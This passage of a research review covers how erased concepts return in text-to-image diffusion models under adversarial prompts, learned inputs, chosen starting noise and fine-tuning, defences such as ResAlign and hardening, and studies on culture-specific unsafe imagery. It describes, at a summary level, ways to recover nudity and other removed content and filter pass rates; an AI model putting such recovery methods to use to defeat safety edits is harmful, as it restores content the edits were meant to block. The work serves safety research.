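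Training against prompts clearly works against prompts, but the protection doesn't carry over reliably to other probes. AdvUnlearn and STEREO kept nudity to about 1 per cent of pictures or less, however the researchers searched for wording. With a learned input, AdvUnlearn failed about half the time and RECE about a fifth of the time. The learned-input results call for some caution, though, because the same probe produced nudity in only 3.5 per cent of pictures from the unedited model, which can certainly draw it.

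With chosen starting noise, every edit except VisualErase scored about the same as no edit. Results were similar for other concepts. Van Gogh's style appeared in 46 per cent of pictures with STEREO, 68 per cent with AdvUnlearn and 72 per cent with RECE, compared with 76 per cent for the unedited model. In the *TINA+* experiments, five prompt searches never recovered any of three celebrities from STEREO, while chosen starting noise recovered them in 46 to 94 per cent of cases. Since the probe begins with a picture of the concept, some of the apparent recovery could still come from that picture rather than the model.

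The recovery rate also depends on the classifier. In *TINA+*, Xiang and colleagues used NudeNet and reported a rate of 97.5 per cent for nudity with STEREO. NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures, so for the table above they switched to a vision-language model, and the rate was 47.5 per cent. The comparison with the unedited model is therefore more informative than either percentage.

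VisualErase resists this probe because of how it is trained. Its developers pair each picture of the concept with a copy without it, such as a nude with the same figure clothed. They train the denoiser to turn a noisy version of the first picture into the second, both with the original prompt and with an empty one like the one TINA+ uses. When they trained VisualErase to erase Van Gogh's style using only the original prompts, the probe still brought the style back in 66 per cent of pictures, compared with 2 per cent when they used only empty prompts.

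VisualErase passes a test that closely resembles its training, and the same team developed both the method and the test. This is a useful advance, since earlier edits failed the test, but it doesn't show how VisualErase would do against a new kind of probe, such as SAE-Audit. The method also needs pictures of the unwanted concept, which rules it out for CSAM.

An edit made to withstand one kind of probe can fail against another. *AEGIS* (February 2026) presents an edit designed to resist adversarial prompts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (November 2026) tested it with a probe that keeps the ordinary prompt and varies only the starting noise. The erased concepts came back 97 per cent of the time with AEGIS, and more than half the time with each of the seven other methods tested. The paper also proposes an edit that its developers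 found harder to reverse, but so far the evidence comes from probes they chose themselves.

### What resistance costs

In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, the edits that best resisted the probes did the most damage to other concepts. UCE kept 75.0 per cent recognition of other concepts, but a learned input brought back the erased concept 71.2 per cent of the time. Gradient ascent almost always prevented this but reduced recognition of other concepts by 23 points. STEREO reduced it by almost the same amount. *AEGIS* calls robust erasure without such losses a "central, unsolved problem".

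The trade-off between preventing recovery and preserving other concepts varies a good deal, however. With a learned input, the recovery rate was 65.9 per cent for ESD-x and 31.8 per cent for ESD-u, which lost less than one point of recognition for other concepts. A developer choosing between the two to erase an object, rather than an artist's style, would have little reason to prefer ESD-x.

The damage to other concepts also depends on how many the developer erases. RECE lost only about three points compared with UCE when Lu and colleagues erased one concept at a time, but it ruined the model's images of other celebrities when Sun and colleagues erased 100 people. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found RECE slightly more resistant to adversarial prompts than its own method, but worse at preserving general concepts.

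VisualErase may offer a better trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving others. Erasing Van Gogh raised its FID on everyday scenes only from 14.0 to 14.7. But STEREO's FID rose only to 15.8 in the same test, and Lu and colleagues found that STEREO had lost about a third of the model's ability to draw other concepts, so a small rise in FID doesn't rule out such damage. A better test of VisualErase would be to erase Van Gogh and then request images in the style of Monet, Munch and other painters with similar brushwork.

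Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who has access to the model. Users of a closed-weight model can usually vary little except the prompt, so the resistance of STEREO or AdvUnlearn is useful there. Attacks that use learned inputs, borrowed features or calculated starting noise generally require access to the weights. Anyone with that access can also fine-tune the model. Pham and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from their tests in 2023 because they considered it a trivial way to bring a concept back.

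## What happens when an edited model is trained further

Most people fine-tune an image model so it can draw their dog or match a company's style, not to bring back an erased concept. Researchers have found that even this harmless training can undo an edit. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns that many users don't know about this risk, and that it also affects companies that keep their weights closed but sell fine-tuning as a service.

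Accidental recovery is also better evidence than deliberate recovery that an edit left the erased concept in the model. If the new pictures don't show that concept, whatever comes back must have been in the edited model already.

### Accidental recovery

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues tested this in detail in *Unstable Unlearning*. They applied seven editing methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four tasks: erasing 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and four kinds of unsafe content (hate, harassment, violence and self-harm). They then fine-tuned each edited model on pictures of the same general type that excluded the erased concepts, such as pictures of ten other celebrities. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept before and after fine-tuning. SDD, EraseDiff and Scissorhands, like ESD and SalUn, edit the model by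 training it.

| Edit | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
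| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

ESD lost nearly all its effect on celebrities and objects. MACE lost part of its effect on celebrities and none on objects, and UCE hardly changed. Some of the smaller rises mean little. SalUn had barely erased the objects before the further training, and the Iron Man figures move in steps of one-thirtieth, which suggests they come from few pictures.

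UCE's stability on unsafe content is also unimpressive, because it had probably removed little to begin with. The paper gives no rate for the unedited model, but the researchers chose prompts for which the Q16 classifier had flagged at least seven of ten earlier pictures, so that rate was probably 70 per cent or more. Four of the other edits ended up between 84 and 88 per cent after fine-tuning, which may be close to the unedited model's rate. If so, UCE's 64.9 per cent means it had removed at most about a quarter of the flagged pictures, leaving little for fine-tuning to bring back. ESD had removed more, but fine-tuning brought most of it back. The contrast was sharper on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where ESD's rate rose from 15.5 to 78.0 per cent and UCE's from 65.2 to 71.5.

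The celebrity result is much stronger evidence for UCE, because UCE had erased nearly all 100 people. Suriyakumar and colleagues also fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers, which are the ones UCE edits, and recognition stayed below 1 per cent, so the erasure did not last merely because the new training left those weights alone. They conjecture that UCE is robust because it ties a name directly to something more general, such as "a celebrity", whereas MACE mainly edits the words around the name and relies partly on fine-tuning.

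ESD may also have done so badly because it damages the model's ability to draw celebrities in general. When Sun and colleagues erased 100 celebrities with ESD, the model lost most of its ability to draw other celebrities too. Fine-tuning on a few famous faces could repair that damage and restore the erased people along with everyone else. UCE left 58.7 per cent of the erased celebrities recognisable in Sun and colleagues' test, but 0.1 per cent in this one. The two teams evidently set UCE up differently, so its stability under further training may also depend on the set-up.

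After fine-tuning, edited models occasionally drew an erased concept that the prompt had not asked for. For example, a model with cars erased drew a car when asked for an aeroplane. This was rare, happening in at most about eight of every thousand prompts for any edit.

### General-purpose training data

Pictures of other celebrities are somewhat related to the erased celebrities, so it matters whether fine-tuning on more general data has the same effect. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, using two general collections of pictures of characters, styles and other subjects. Before fine-tuning, a model edited with AdvUnlearn produced nudity for 1.8 per cent of the sexual prompts in I2P. Afterwards it did so for 10.4 per cent with one collection and 29.8 per cent with the other, compared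 with 36.0 per cent for the unedited model.

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven edits of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It gave each edit a robustness score, which is higher if the model's pictures become less harmful, or only slightly more harmful, after fine-tuning on harmless data. The table shows six of the edits. The first and last columns test the same fine-tuned models, but the last uses adversarial prompts.

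| Edit | General pictures, all weights trained | General pictures, small added modules trained | Captions in other languages | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| UCE | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| ESD | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| MACE | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| STEREO | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

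These scores are useful for ranking edits but not for estimating how many unsafe pictures a model will produce. The printed formula gives a score of 0.5 to a model that doesn't change at all, which is hard to reconcile with so many scores near 1.

Surprisingly, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which resist prompt searches extremely well, are among the least stable edits when someone trains all the weights on general pictures. Training a model to withstand unusual prompts evidently doesn't protect it against changes to its weights. UCE and RECE are the most stable. The pattern was similar on newer models, where UCE scored 0.86 on SDXL and 0.85 on Stable Diffusion 3, and ESD scored 0.60 and 0.56.

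Training only small added modules, which is how many people customise a model, did less damage to several edits. But those runs were also shorter, so it's unclear whether the method or the shorter training helped. Captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi did more damage than English ones to most of the edits, though not to MACE.

A developer who checked only whether the fine-tuning had worked could easily miss the problem. Image quality, as measured by FID, improved after fine-tuning for all eleven edits, and none of the edited models became worse at following harmless prompts.

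### A linear theory

To explain accidental recovery, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a denoiser simple enough for exact mathematics. It is a single matrix *W*, which multiplies the noisy picture to predict the noise. The erased concept occupies a set of directions, *C*, and perfect erasure means that *W* has no component along them. The gradients from the new training (the directions in which it pushes the weights) span another set, *S*. If the two sets overlap, part of the push falls along the erased directions. The paper's lower limit for that part is

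size of the gradient along *C* ≥ 2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

Here γ measures the overlap, from 0 to 1, and α falls from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure noise, so the limit is highest when the picture is mostly noise. In a second formula, for the resulting change in the weights, a small gradient can cause a large change if the new pictures vary little along the erased directions, because the training then barely restricts movement in those directions.

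A toy case, which simplifies even this model, shows how a small overlap can add up. Suppose the concept occupies one direction, and the edit has reduced the model's component along it from 1 to 0. Fine-tuning then applies a constant gradient of length 1, with an overlap of 0.1 towards the erased direction. With a step size of 0.05, each step restores 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 of the component. After 100 steps, the model has regained

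100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5

or half of what the edit removed. With an overlap of 0.01 it would have regained only a twentieth, and with a gradient pointing the other way the concept would have moved further out of reach. Real gradients also shrink and change direction as training goes on.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap makes some recovery inevitable, but their formulas don't quite establish this. They define γ by the smallest overlap in any direction of the new gradients, so if even one direction has no overlap, γ is zero and the formula doesn't guarantee any recovery. The formulas also give the size of the movement along the erased direction but not its sign, so the movement might suppress the concept instead of restoring it. The theory is still a reasonable account of how training on one face could revive another. It also suggests measuring the overlap in real models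 after ESD and after UCE to see whether UCE's is smaller. The researchers leave open whether their analysis extends to nonlinear models, which include every real denoiser.

### Deliberate recovery

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, deliberately tried to reverse ESD and UCE edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using two kinds of fine-tuning. The table shows how often a classifier recognised ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes, in the generated images. The unedited model's rate was 74.9 per cent.

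| Edit | After erasure | After the first kind of fine-tuning | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Recovering the one object that was timed took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Fine-tuning did not always bring an object back. The figure for golf balls, which UCE had failed to erase, fell from 68.5 to 15.0 per cent after the second kind of fine-tuning, presumably because the training damaged the model. The first kind also restored five artists' styles that ESD had erased, raising a score for similarity to the style's description from 0.093 to 0.217, compared with 0.219 before erasure.

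Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE suppress a concept without removing it. They argue that if a small change to the weights and the prompt brings a concept back, the edit never removed it. This test is too strict, because a model can also quickly learn a concept it never knew, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 did with the Pokémon character Sprigatito. A comparison with a model that had never learned the ten objects would show how much of the recovery was new learning. The notation also doesn't make clear whether the unedited model guided the first kind of fine-tuning. If it did, some of the restored ability was copied from that model.

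Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LURE*, tried to restore several erased concepts at once. They used three edits, UCE, RECE and the newer SPEED, each to erase the same four kinds of object. The unedited model's pictures of these objects were recognisable 97 per cent of the time on average. UCE and RECE cut that rate to practically zero, and fine-tuning brought it back to 97 and 87 per cent respectively. SPEED cut it to 11 per cent, and fine-tuning raised it to 99 per cent. Averaged over all ten kinds of object in the test, including six that were never erased, the restored models did about as well as the original, so recovery had not ruined the rest of the model.

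They also restored characters, celebrities and three kinds of unsafe content: blood, nudity and weapons. For the unsafe content, a score for how well images match their prompts fell from 28.8 to 22.4 after UCE, then returned to 28.7.

The recognition rates somewhat overstate the chance of success on a single attempt, because the method includes a check that rejects pictures in which the intended concept isn't the most likely one. In a separate test, removing the check made little difference for English springers but cut recognition of tench, a kind of fish, from 69.6 to 36.2 per cent.

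*LURE* also offers a theory in which the match between prompt and picture depends on the text, the model's weights and the state of the picture during generation. Under certain smoothness conditions, the researchers argue, a change to any of the three can restore an erased concept. For the weights, this is true but not very informative, since the developer could restore the concept by reversing the edit. The practical question is how much data and computing someone without the original weights would need. The theory sets no limit on either, but the experiments suggest that very little is enough.

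*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports another successful reversal, of edits that developers make by fine-tuning.

### Why UCE passes one test and fails another

Content removed with UCE stayed removed after fine-tuning on harmless pictures, but it could be recovered with learned inputs or with fine-tuning meant to restore it. These results are compatible because each test uses a different meaning of "removed".

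Suppose fine-tuning on harmless pictures doesn't change the edited matrix in the two-dimensional example of UCE. The concept's name still leads to the replacement, so UCE passes the test for accidental recovery. But the unlisted input that produced the concept's old output still produces it, and a probe that searches for inputs can find that input.

Using ordinary prompts after harmless fine-tuning tests whether removal lasts in the weakest sense, which is that ordinary prompts don't produce the concept. Learned inputs test the stronger claim that no input produces it, and deliberate fine-tuning tests whether it is hard to relearn. Fine-tuning on pictures of an erased celebrity trains the model to reconnect the name with the face, which pictures of other celebrities don't specifically do.

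The same split appears within *SPQR*. After fine-tuning on general pictures, UCE scored 0.94 on ordinary unsafe prompts but 0.38 on adversarial ones. A company that fine-tunes its own model on harmless data might sensibly choose UCE to remove a list of names, but it would give little protection once the weights were public.

### Edits designed to survive fine-tuning

Several teams have tried to make edits last. *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, an early attempt by Pan, Gao and colleagues, separates harmful and harmless pictures in the model's internal representation so that harmful ones are harder to relearn. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) takes a more aggressive approach, training the model so that fine-tuning on the erased concept destroys related harmless knowledge and leaves the attacker with a damaged model.

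Li and colleagues compared these defences with their own, ResAlign. They also adapted IMMA, a method for preventing people from teaching a model particular concepts, for this test. The table shows the share of sexual prompts that produced nudity after harmless fine-tuning on each of their two general collections.

| Edit | Before fine-tuning | After the first collection | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
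| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| Pan and colleagues, better version | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% |
| Meta-Unlearning | – | 11.3% | 15.2% |
| IMMA | – | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

The method by Pan and colleagues did worse than ESD, which is not designed to withstand fine-tuning. It also raised FID on everyday scenes from 16.9 to 47.2. ResAlign did best by a wide margin, though its rate still rose considerably with the second collection.

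ResAlign works by rehearsing the fine-tuning. During the edit, it repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy, and measures how much of the unsafe ability has returned. It then adjusts the original weights to reduce that amount. The quantity it minimises is

harm now + α × damage to other pictures + β × (harm after fine-tuning − harm now)

where α and β set the importance of the last two terms. Many ordinary edits minimise something like the first two. To work out exactly how the original weights affect the fine-tuned copy, the program would have to trace back through every training step. Li and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the copy stays close to the original, which allows a much cheaper approximation. The whole edit takes about an hour on one graphics processor.

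Most of the benefit comes from varying the rehearsal data. Without rehearsal, the rate after the first collection was 22.7 per cent, and rehearsing on a single fixed dataset lowered it only to 18.3 per cent. Varying the data lowered it to 3.2 per cent, and varying the training settings as well lowered it to 1.9 per cent.

Editing has little effect on ordinary customisation. Li and colleagues trained the edited and unedited models on pictures of a particular dog, a set of faces, Pokémon and artists' styles. A score for resemblance to the training pictures was 0.861 for the dog with the edited model, compared with 0.876 with the unedited one. For the faces it was 0.551 compared with 0.567, and for the artworks it was slightly higher with the edited model. Nudity stayed at or below 0.5 per cent in all four cases. A more noticeable drawback is that the edited model can produce distorted, mosaic-like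 pictures for unsafe prompts and for related prompts that may be harmless. Using ESD's training objective for the harm term is meant to give more sensible pictures, but nudity after fine-tuning then rose to 8.2 and 11.8 per cent. The standard version also needs examples of the unwanted content, so it cannot be used to remove CSAM.

In the paper's hardest test, the fine-tuning data included sexually explicit pictures. Once these made up a fifth of the data, models with most of the older edits produced unsafe images nearly as often as the unedited model. ResAlign's rate also rose with the share of explicit pictures but stayed well below the others. Li and colleagues still doubt that perfect resistance is possible, because an attacker can teach the model the erased concept as if it were new, and image models learn new concepts easily.

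Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, instead harden an already edited model. They choose concepts that look like the erased one, such as pearls and ping-pong balls if the erased concept is golf balls, and find the directions in the network that respond to them. They then train the edited model a little further, allowing only changes at right angles to those directions. The process takes about six minutes, compared with two hours for Meta-Unlearning, and uses less than a third of the memory.

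*The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025) tested whether erased concepts return by fine-tuning edited models on ten related concepts, one after another. It counted a concept as having returned when a classifier recognised it in at least 30 per cent of pictures and a second score agreed. The table gives the results at ten checkpoints, numbered 0 to 9, for ESD-u, the version of ESD that does not change the cross-attention layers.

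| Defence | Van Gogh returns | Highest recognition | Golf balls return | Highest recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Checkpoint 6 | 71.4% | Checkpoint 1 | 75.0% |
| Hardening | Never | 28.6% | Checkpoint 4 | 40.0% |
| Meta-Unlearning | Checkpoint 7 | 35.2% | Never | 22.5% |

Aladawi and colleagues suggest that hardening suits styles, which a network stores in many places, and that Meta-Unlearning suits objects, but one style and one object are weak evidence for a general rule. The Van Gogh results reported as "never" and "checkpoint 7" are also close, at 28.6 and 35.2 per cent, on either side of the 30 per cent threshold. Both defences clearly reduced recovery, but neither brought recognition back down to the roughly 5 per cent that ESD had achieved before fine-tuning.

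Hardening also can't make up for a failed edit. UCE had left golf balls recognisable in 80 per cent of pictures, and fine-tuning raised that to 95 per cent with or without hardening. The paper describes the method as guaranteeing that later fine-tuning can't undo an erasure, but golf balls returned after ESD-u, which contradicts this. The restriction applies only to the developer's own hardening steps, and a later user can change the weights in any direction. The experiments track only the erased concepts, so they don't show how well a hardened model learns new ones.

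Meta-Unlearning could interfere more with customisation. Aladawi and colleagues object that its self-destruction would be set off by legitimate training as well as by an attack. An artist who trains the model on their own pictures might cause some of the same damage if those pictures resemble an erased style.

The published tests probably use weaker attacks than a determined attacker would. *One Step to the Side* (2026) surveys 15 defences against malicious fine-tuning across AI models in general and finds that researchers mostly tested them against fixed attacks, which are not adapted to the defence. Li and colleagues report that ResAlign also withstands attacks adapted to it. This is a better test, but the same team designed both the attacks and the defence. A developer could safely rely on an edit after releasing the weights only if the edited model were harder to teach unsafe content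 than the filtered image models were.

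## Who decides what is unsafe: studies across cultures

Every filter or edit needs a definition of what to remove. Most research on removal uses an existing definition, usually nudity, violence or a list of forbidden categories, and measures how well a method removes content that fits it.

Some pictures offend people in one place and look ordinary elsewhere, so they don't fit any worldwide definition of unsafe content. In parts of East Asia, putting a green cap on a man is a way to mock him for having an unfaithful wife. In parts of Europe, two raised fingers with the back of the hand facing outwards are an insult. At a village tea stall in South Asia, a stack of cups set apart from the rest can be a sign of caste discrimination. Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of such scenes in *CuRSE-Bench* to test whether safety tools recognise them.

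### A label for each region

An ordinary classifier gives each image *x* one label, *f*(*x*), which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. No single label is right for the image of the man in the green cap. Jang and colleagues treat harm as depending on both the image and the culture, so the label becomes *f*(*x*, *r*), where *r* is the region. The green cap image is labelled 1 where people know the insult and 0 elsewhere.

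Even this label leaves out a picture's purpose. A photograph of the separate cups could be used to humiliate people or to illustrate a news report about caste.

### How CuRSE-Bench was built

The benchmark has 10,709 short descriptions of scenes that look ordinary but carry a harmful meaning in one of six regions: East Asia, South Asia, the Middle East, Europe, North America and South America. Another 2,648 descriptions, used as controls, show harm that anyone can recognise, such as a robber pointing a gun at a shop assistant. The scenes cover ten kinds of harm, including hate, mockery, fraud, and political and religious offence.

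The culture-specific scenes come from a list of 1,452 symbols, gestures and practices. A language model drafted candidates from sources such as the Anti-Defamation League's catalogue of hate symbols, German reports on banned extremist emblems and a survey of untouchability in 1,589 villages. Each entry needed two independent sources and had to look unremarkable to outsiders. Two student researchers per region, at least one of them a native speaker, judged every candidate independently. Their agreement was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then wrote about seven scenes for each entry, and at least one native speaker from outside the team reviewed every scene the researchers kept.

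The sourcing is careful, but few people did the final check. The 26 native speakers included one from India, one from Brazil and one from Argentina, and the last two covered all 1,893 South American scenes. Most of Africa, Central Asia and Oceania are missing. The regional groupings are also rough. Pakistan, for example, falls under the Middle East because the team grouped some countries by religion. Jang and colleagues stress that a "harmful" label doesn't mean a whole community would agree with it.

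### The 0.82-point gap

A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, then rated every description seven times, scoring from 0 to 10 how strongly the scene fits a named kind of harm. Six times, its prompt assigned it the role of an anthropologist of one region and included a paragraph of general knowledge about that region's history, religion and taboos. The seventh time, the prompt included no regional information.

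| Scenes | Judge for the scene's region | Judge without cultural context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-specific | 7.74 | 6.92 | 0.82 |
| Controls | 6.63 | 6.65 | −0.02 |

The gap was largest for political scenes, ranging from 0.97 in the Middle East to 2.15 in East Asia. It was slightly negative for fraud and self-harm, which people can usually recognise without local knowledge. On average, the judge for a scene's own region also scored the scene 0.85 points higher than the other five regional judges.

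Even without cultural context, the judge gave the apparently innocent scenes a higher average score than the controls, probably because the question named the kind of harm to look for. A real filter isn't told this, so it might miss more than the 0.82 points suggest, as Jang and colleagues point out. A test on generated pictures of South Asian scenes supports this. South Asian judges rated the pictures 7.5 for offensiveness, compared with 3.1 from judges for other regions. But the test had only 132 pictures, spread over five versions of the method.

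The team also ran some of the culture-specific scenes through the filters of five image generators, and 96.3 per cent got past both the prompt filter and the image filter, compared with about 88 per cent of the controls. Llama Guard 4, a separate text filter, blocked slightly more of the culture-specific scenes than of the controls (54.4 per cent compared with 50.5). These filters are weak in general, and the culture-specific weakness appears mainly in particular categories, such as religious scenes, of which Llama Guard blocked only 37 per cent.

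### Language models as regional judges

Native speakers confirmed that the scenes are harmful, but the 0.82 figure comes entirely from a language model playing different roles. Nobody asked people from other regions to score the same scenes.

The result is sensitive to wording. In a pilot, Jang and colleagues told every judge to consider coded and culture-specific meanings, and told the regional judges not to inflate their scores. The gap disappeared with these two instructions (−0.10) but was 0.59 without them. They explain that the first instruction tells the judge without cultural context what to look for. If so, the model could already recognize many of the codes when prompted to look for them, and part of the blind spot would be easy to fix.

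Another test kept the East Asian role and changed only the regional knowledge. The average score was 7.67 with East Asian knowledge, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with European knowledge. Knowledge therefore affected the score, but East Asian knowledge added only 0.22 points over none, while the East Asian gap in the main experiment was 0.95. Although the two runs aren't fully comparable, much of the main gap may come from the rest of the role's instructions.

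The effect also appeared in seven of eight alternative models, each of which showed a larger gap on East Asian scenes than on the controls. But the regional role sometimes changed scores on the controls too. With GPT-5.5, it raised scores by 0.58 points on culture-specific scenes and by 0.25 on controls.

Playing a role can also lower a judge's scores for reasons that have little to do with culture. In an older set of harmful requests, the judge without context scored the ones about health advice 6.8, while the North American, South Asian and East Asian judges scored them 3.2, 3.2 and 4.1. The three regional scores are close, so the role itself probably explains most of the difference.

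### Human raters in two countries

For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues built DIVE, a dataset of ratings from 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnic groups. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 generated pictures with their prompts, and rated how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table gives the average ratings on a scale of 0 to 4.

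| Raters | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

The gap between Black and White raters falls from 0.43 to 0.20 when the question is about other people. A developer can therefore make a panel appear to agree more by asking it to judge on behalf of others.

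Disagreement within groups was much larger than these averages suggest. The chance that a Black rater would give a higher personal harm score than a White rater was 57 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Overall agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In most groups, people agreed with each other about as much as with outsiders, though young Black raters agreed with each other noticeably more.

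Still, a panel's make-up can change its verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels with five ratings per picture, as in a typical safety test. Of the 450 pictures chosen for possible bias, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about one in 18) that a panel of everyone else would probably pass. Trained safety raters and two classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, missed many of the biased pictures that the wider group considered harmful, but the trained raters and LlavaGuard did better on explicit and violent pictures.

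These rates would be lower for ordinary pictures, because the researchers favoured ones on which earlier raters had disagreed. All the raters lived in the United States or Britain, so DIVE provides little evidence about differences between world regions. But people in the same country disagreed, which shows that "region" is too coarse a variable. The study's own groups are also mixed, since "East Asian" includes people whom the recruitment service lists as Middle Eastern.

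DIVE also tested a role-playing model directly against human raters. A small version of Google's Gemma, with 4 billion weights, rated the pictures while playing a member of each group. Its correlation with that group's real ratings was 0.23, compared with 0.02 when it had no role, which is still far too low for it to replace human raters. A larger model, such as the one in CuRSE-Bench, may do better, but it would need the same kind of check.

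### Asking people about their own culture

Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *CuRe*, covered many more countries with far fewer people in each. They used three models to generate pictures of 300 foods, garments, buildings, festivals, artworks and famous people from 64 countries. For each subject and model, three people from the relevant country answered a survey, for a total of 2,700 surveys. Respondents rated how likely they were to find such a thing in their country, how offensive the picture was, and how much it relied on stereotypes. The researchers didn't define "offensive", but they showed examples of stereotypes because people in a pilot had understood the word "stereotype" very differently.

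The researchers report that the better models rely on cultural stereotypes, which lowered people's ratings. Cultural accuracy also improved little as general quality rose. Stable Diffusion 3.5 would beat version 1.5 in about 93 per cent of ordinary side-by-side comparisons, but its average score for how well images fit the country was only 2.99 out of 5, compared with 2.72 for version 1.5.

Each picture had three raters, so one unusual answer matters a great deal. Two South Africans disagreed about a picture of the Kaapse Klopse, a Cape Town carnival. One objected that the person shown was the wrong race, while the other found the picture accurate. Some people also misread the scale. For example, two raters praised a picture of cowboy hats, but one gave it 1 and the other 5.

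Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, argue that such disagreement is part of the result and that averaging hides it. They worked with 59 people from 19 countries, designing the evaluation together in three online workshops and then testing it with evaluators from eight countries. The evaluators gave scores and discussed what was wrong and whom it might harm. The main lesson from the workshops was that members of a culture have to judge pictures of it. The researchers also reject a single universal measure.

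Their method is slow, as they acknowledge, and it could not label a training set. The DIVE raters spent about 40 seconds on each picture. At that pace, rating each of the 800 million images used to train Lens once would take almost nine million hours, and regional standards would require repeating the work for every region. Communities could realistically help write a policy and check samples of a classifier's decisions.

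All these studies test judgments about what is unsafe. None filters or edits a model to remove culture-specific content, so they don't show how well such removal would work or what else it would damage.

### One global filter or six regional models

A developer with regional labels still has to decide how to use them. Suppose six regions each object to 1 per cent of the training images, and no two regions object to the same image.

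| Rule | Images removed | Offensive images left, in each region | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove what any region rejects | 6% | 0% | 1 |
| Remove only what every region rejects | 0% | 1% | 1 |
| Apply each region's own standard | 1% from each model | 0% | 6 |

Under the first rule, five of every six removed images are acceptable to any given region. In a dataset the size of Lens's, that is 40 million images. The loss depends on how much the regions' objections overlap. If all six regions reject the same 1 per cent of images, the global filter removes only those images and regional models are pointless. If the objections are independent, the filter removes 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9 per cent.

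Removing 6 per cent of the training images might hardly affect the model's general quality, but the loss would not be spread evenly across subjects. It could include most pictures of a particular garment, ritual or saint, and the model would then draw that subject badly for everyone.

Regional models avoid this, but training Lens six times would take about 1.15 million graphics-processor hours. Editing takes far less computation. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an edit that takes about 15 minutes on one processor, so six would take an hour and a half. But its edits removed people's identities, nudity and objects. A regional edit would often have to remove an arrangement of ordinary things, such as one stack of cups standing apart from another, and leave the model able to draw cups. Such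 an edit could easily damage related concepts.

A closed-weight service can more simply keep one model and screen its pictures under a different policy in each country. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone can download the version meant for another region.

### A common minimum, regional rules, or neither

Supporters of a common minimum would remove only what nearly every society rejects, with child sexual abuse material as the clearest case. Such a rule is easy to audit and doesn't require anyone to decide who speaks for a region. But it would not cover the green cap or the separate cups. Companies' current lists also go well beyond this minimum, since they include nudity and weapons. Jang and colleagues argue that a single label reflects the perspective of the people who designed and applied it, so a supposedly neutral standard may be one culture's standard applied to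 everyone.

Regional standards address that complaint but again raise the question of who decides. *CRAFT* (Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment that adds regional content. The researchers chose 17 categories of Russian culture and about 8,000 subjects, then fine-tuned the model Kandinsky 3.1 on pictures of them. Human raters found that the model's knowledge of Russian culture improved. The researchers chose the categories themselves and also accepted pictures with elements of other post-Soviet nations' cultures, though a Ukrainian or Kazakh panel might have drawn the boundary elsewhere.

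The more serious worry is that regional standards could become a tool of censorship. Jang and colleagues took some of their vocabulary from lists of terms censored in China, including a 2016 report on how WeChat applied one censorship policy there and another abroad. They therefore left out dissent, resistance and satire of leaders, and kept references that deny atrocities or incite hatred against a group. That line is reasonable for researchers, but a company selling a regional model may not be free to draw it, because the government that lets it operate may want dissent removed too.

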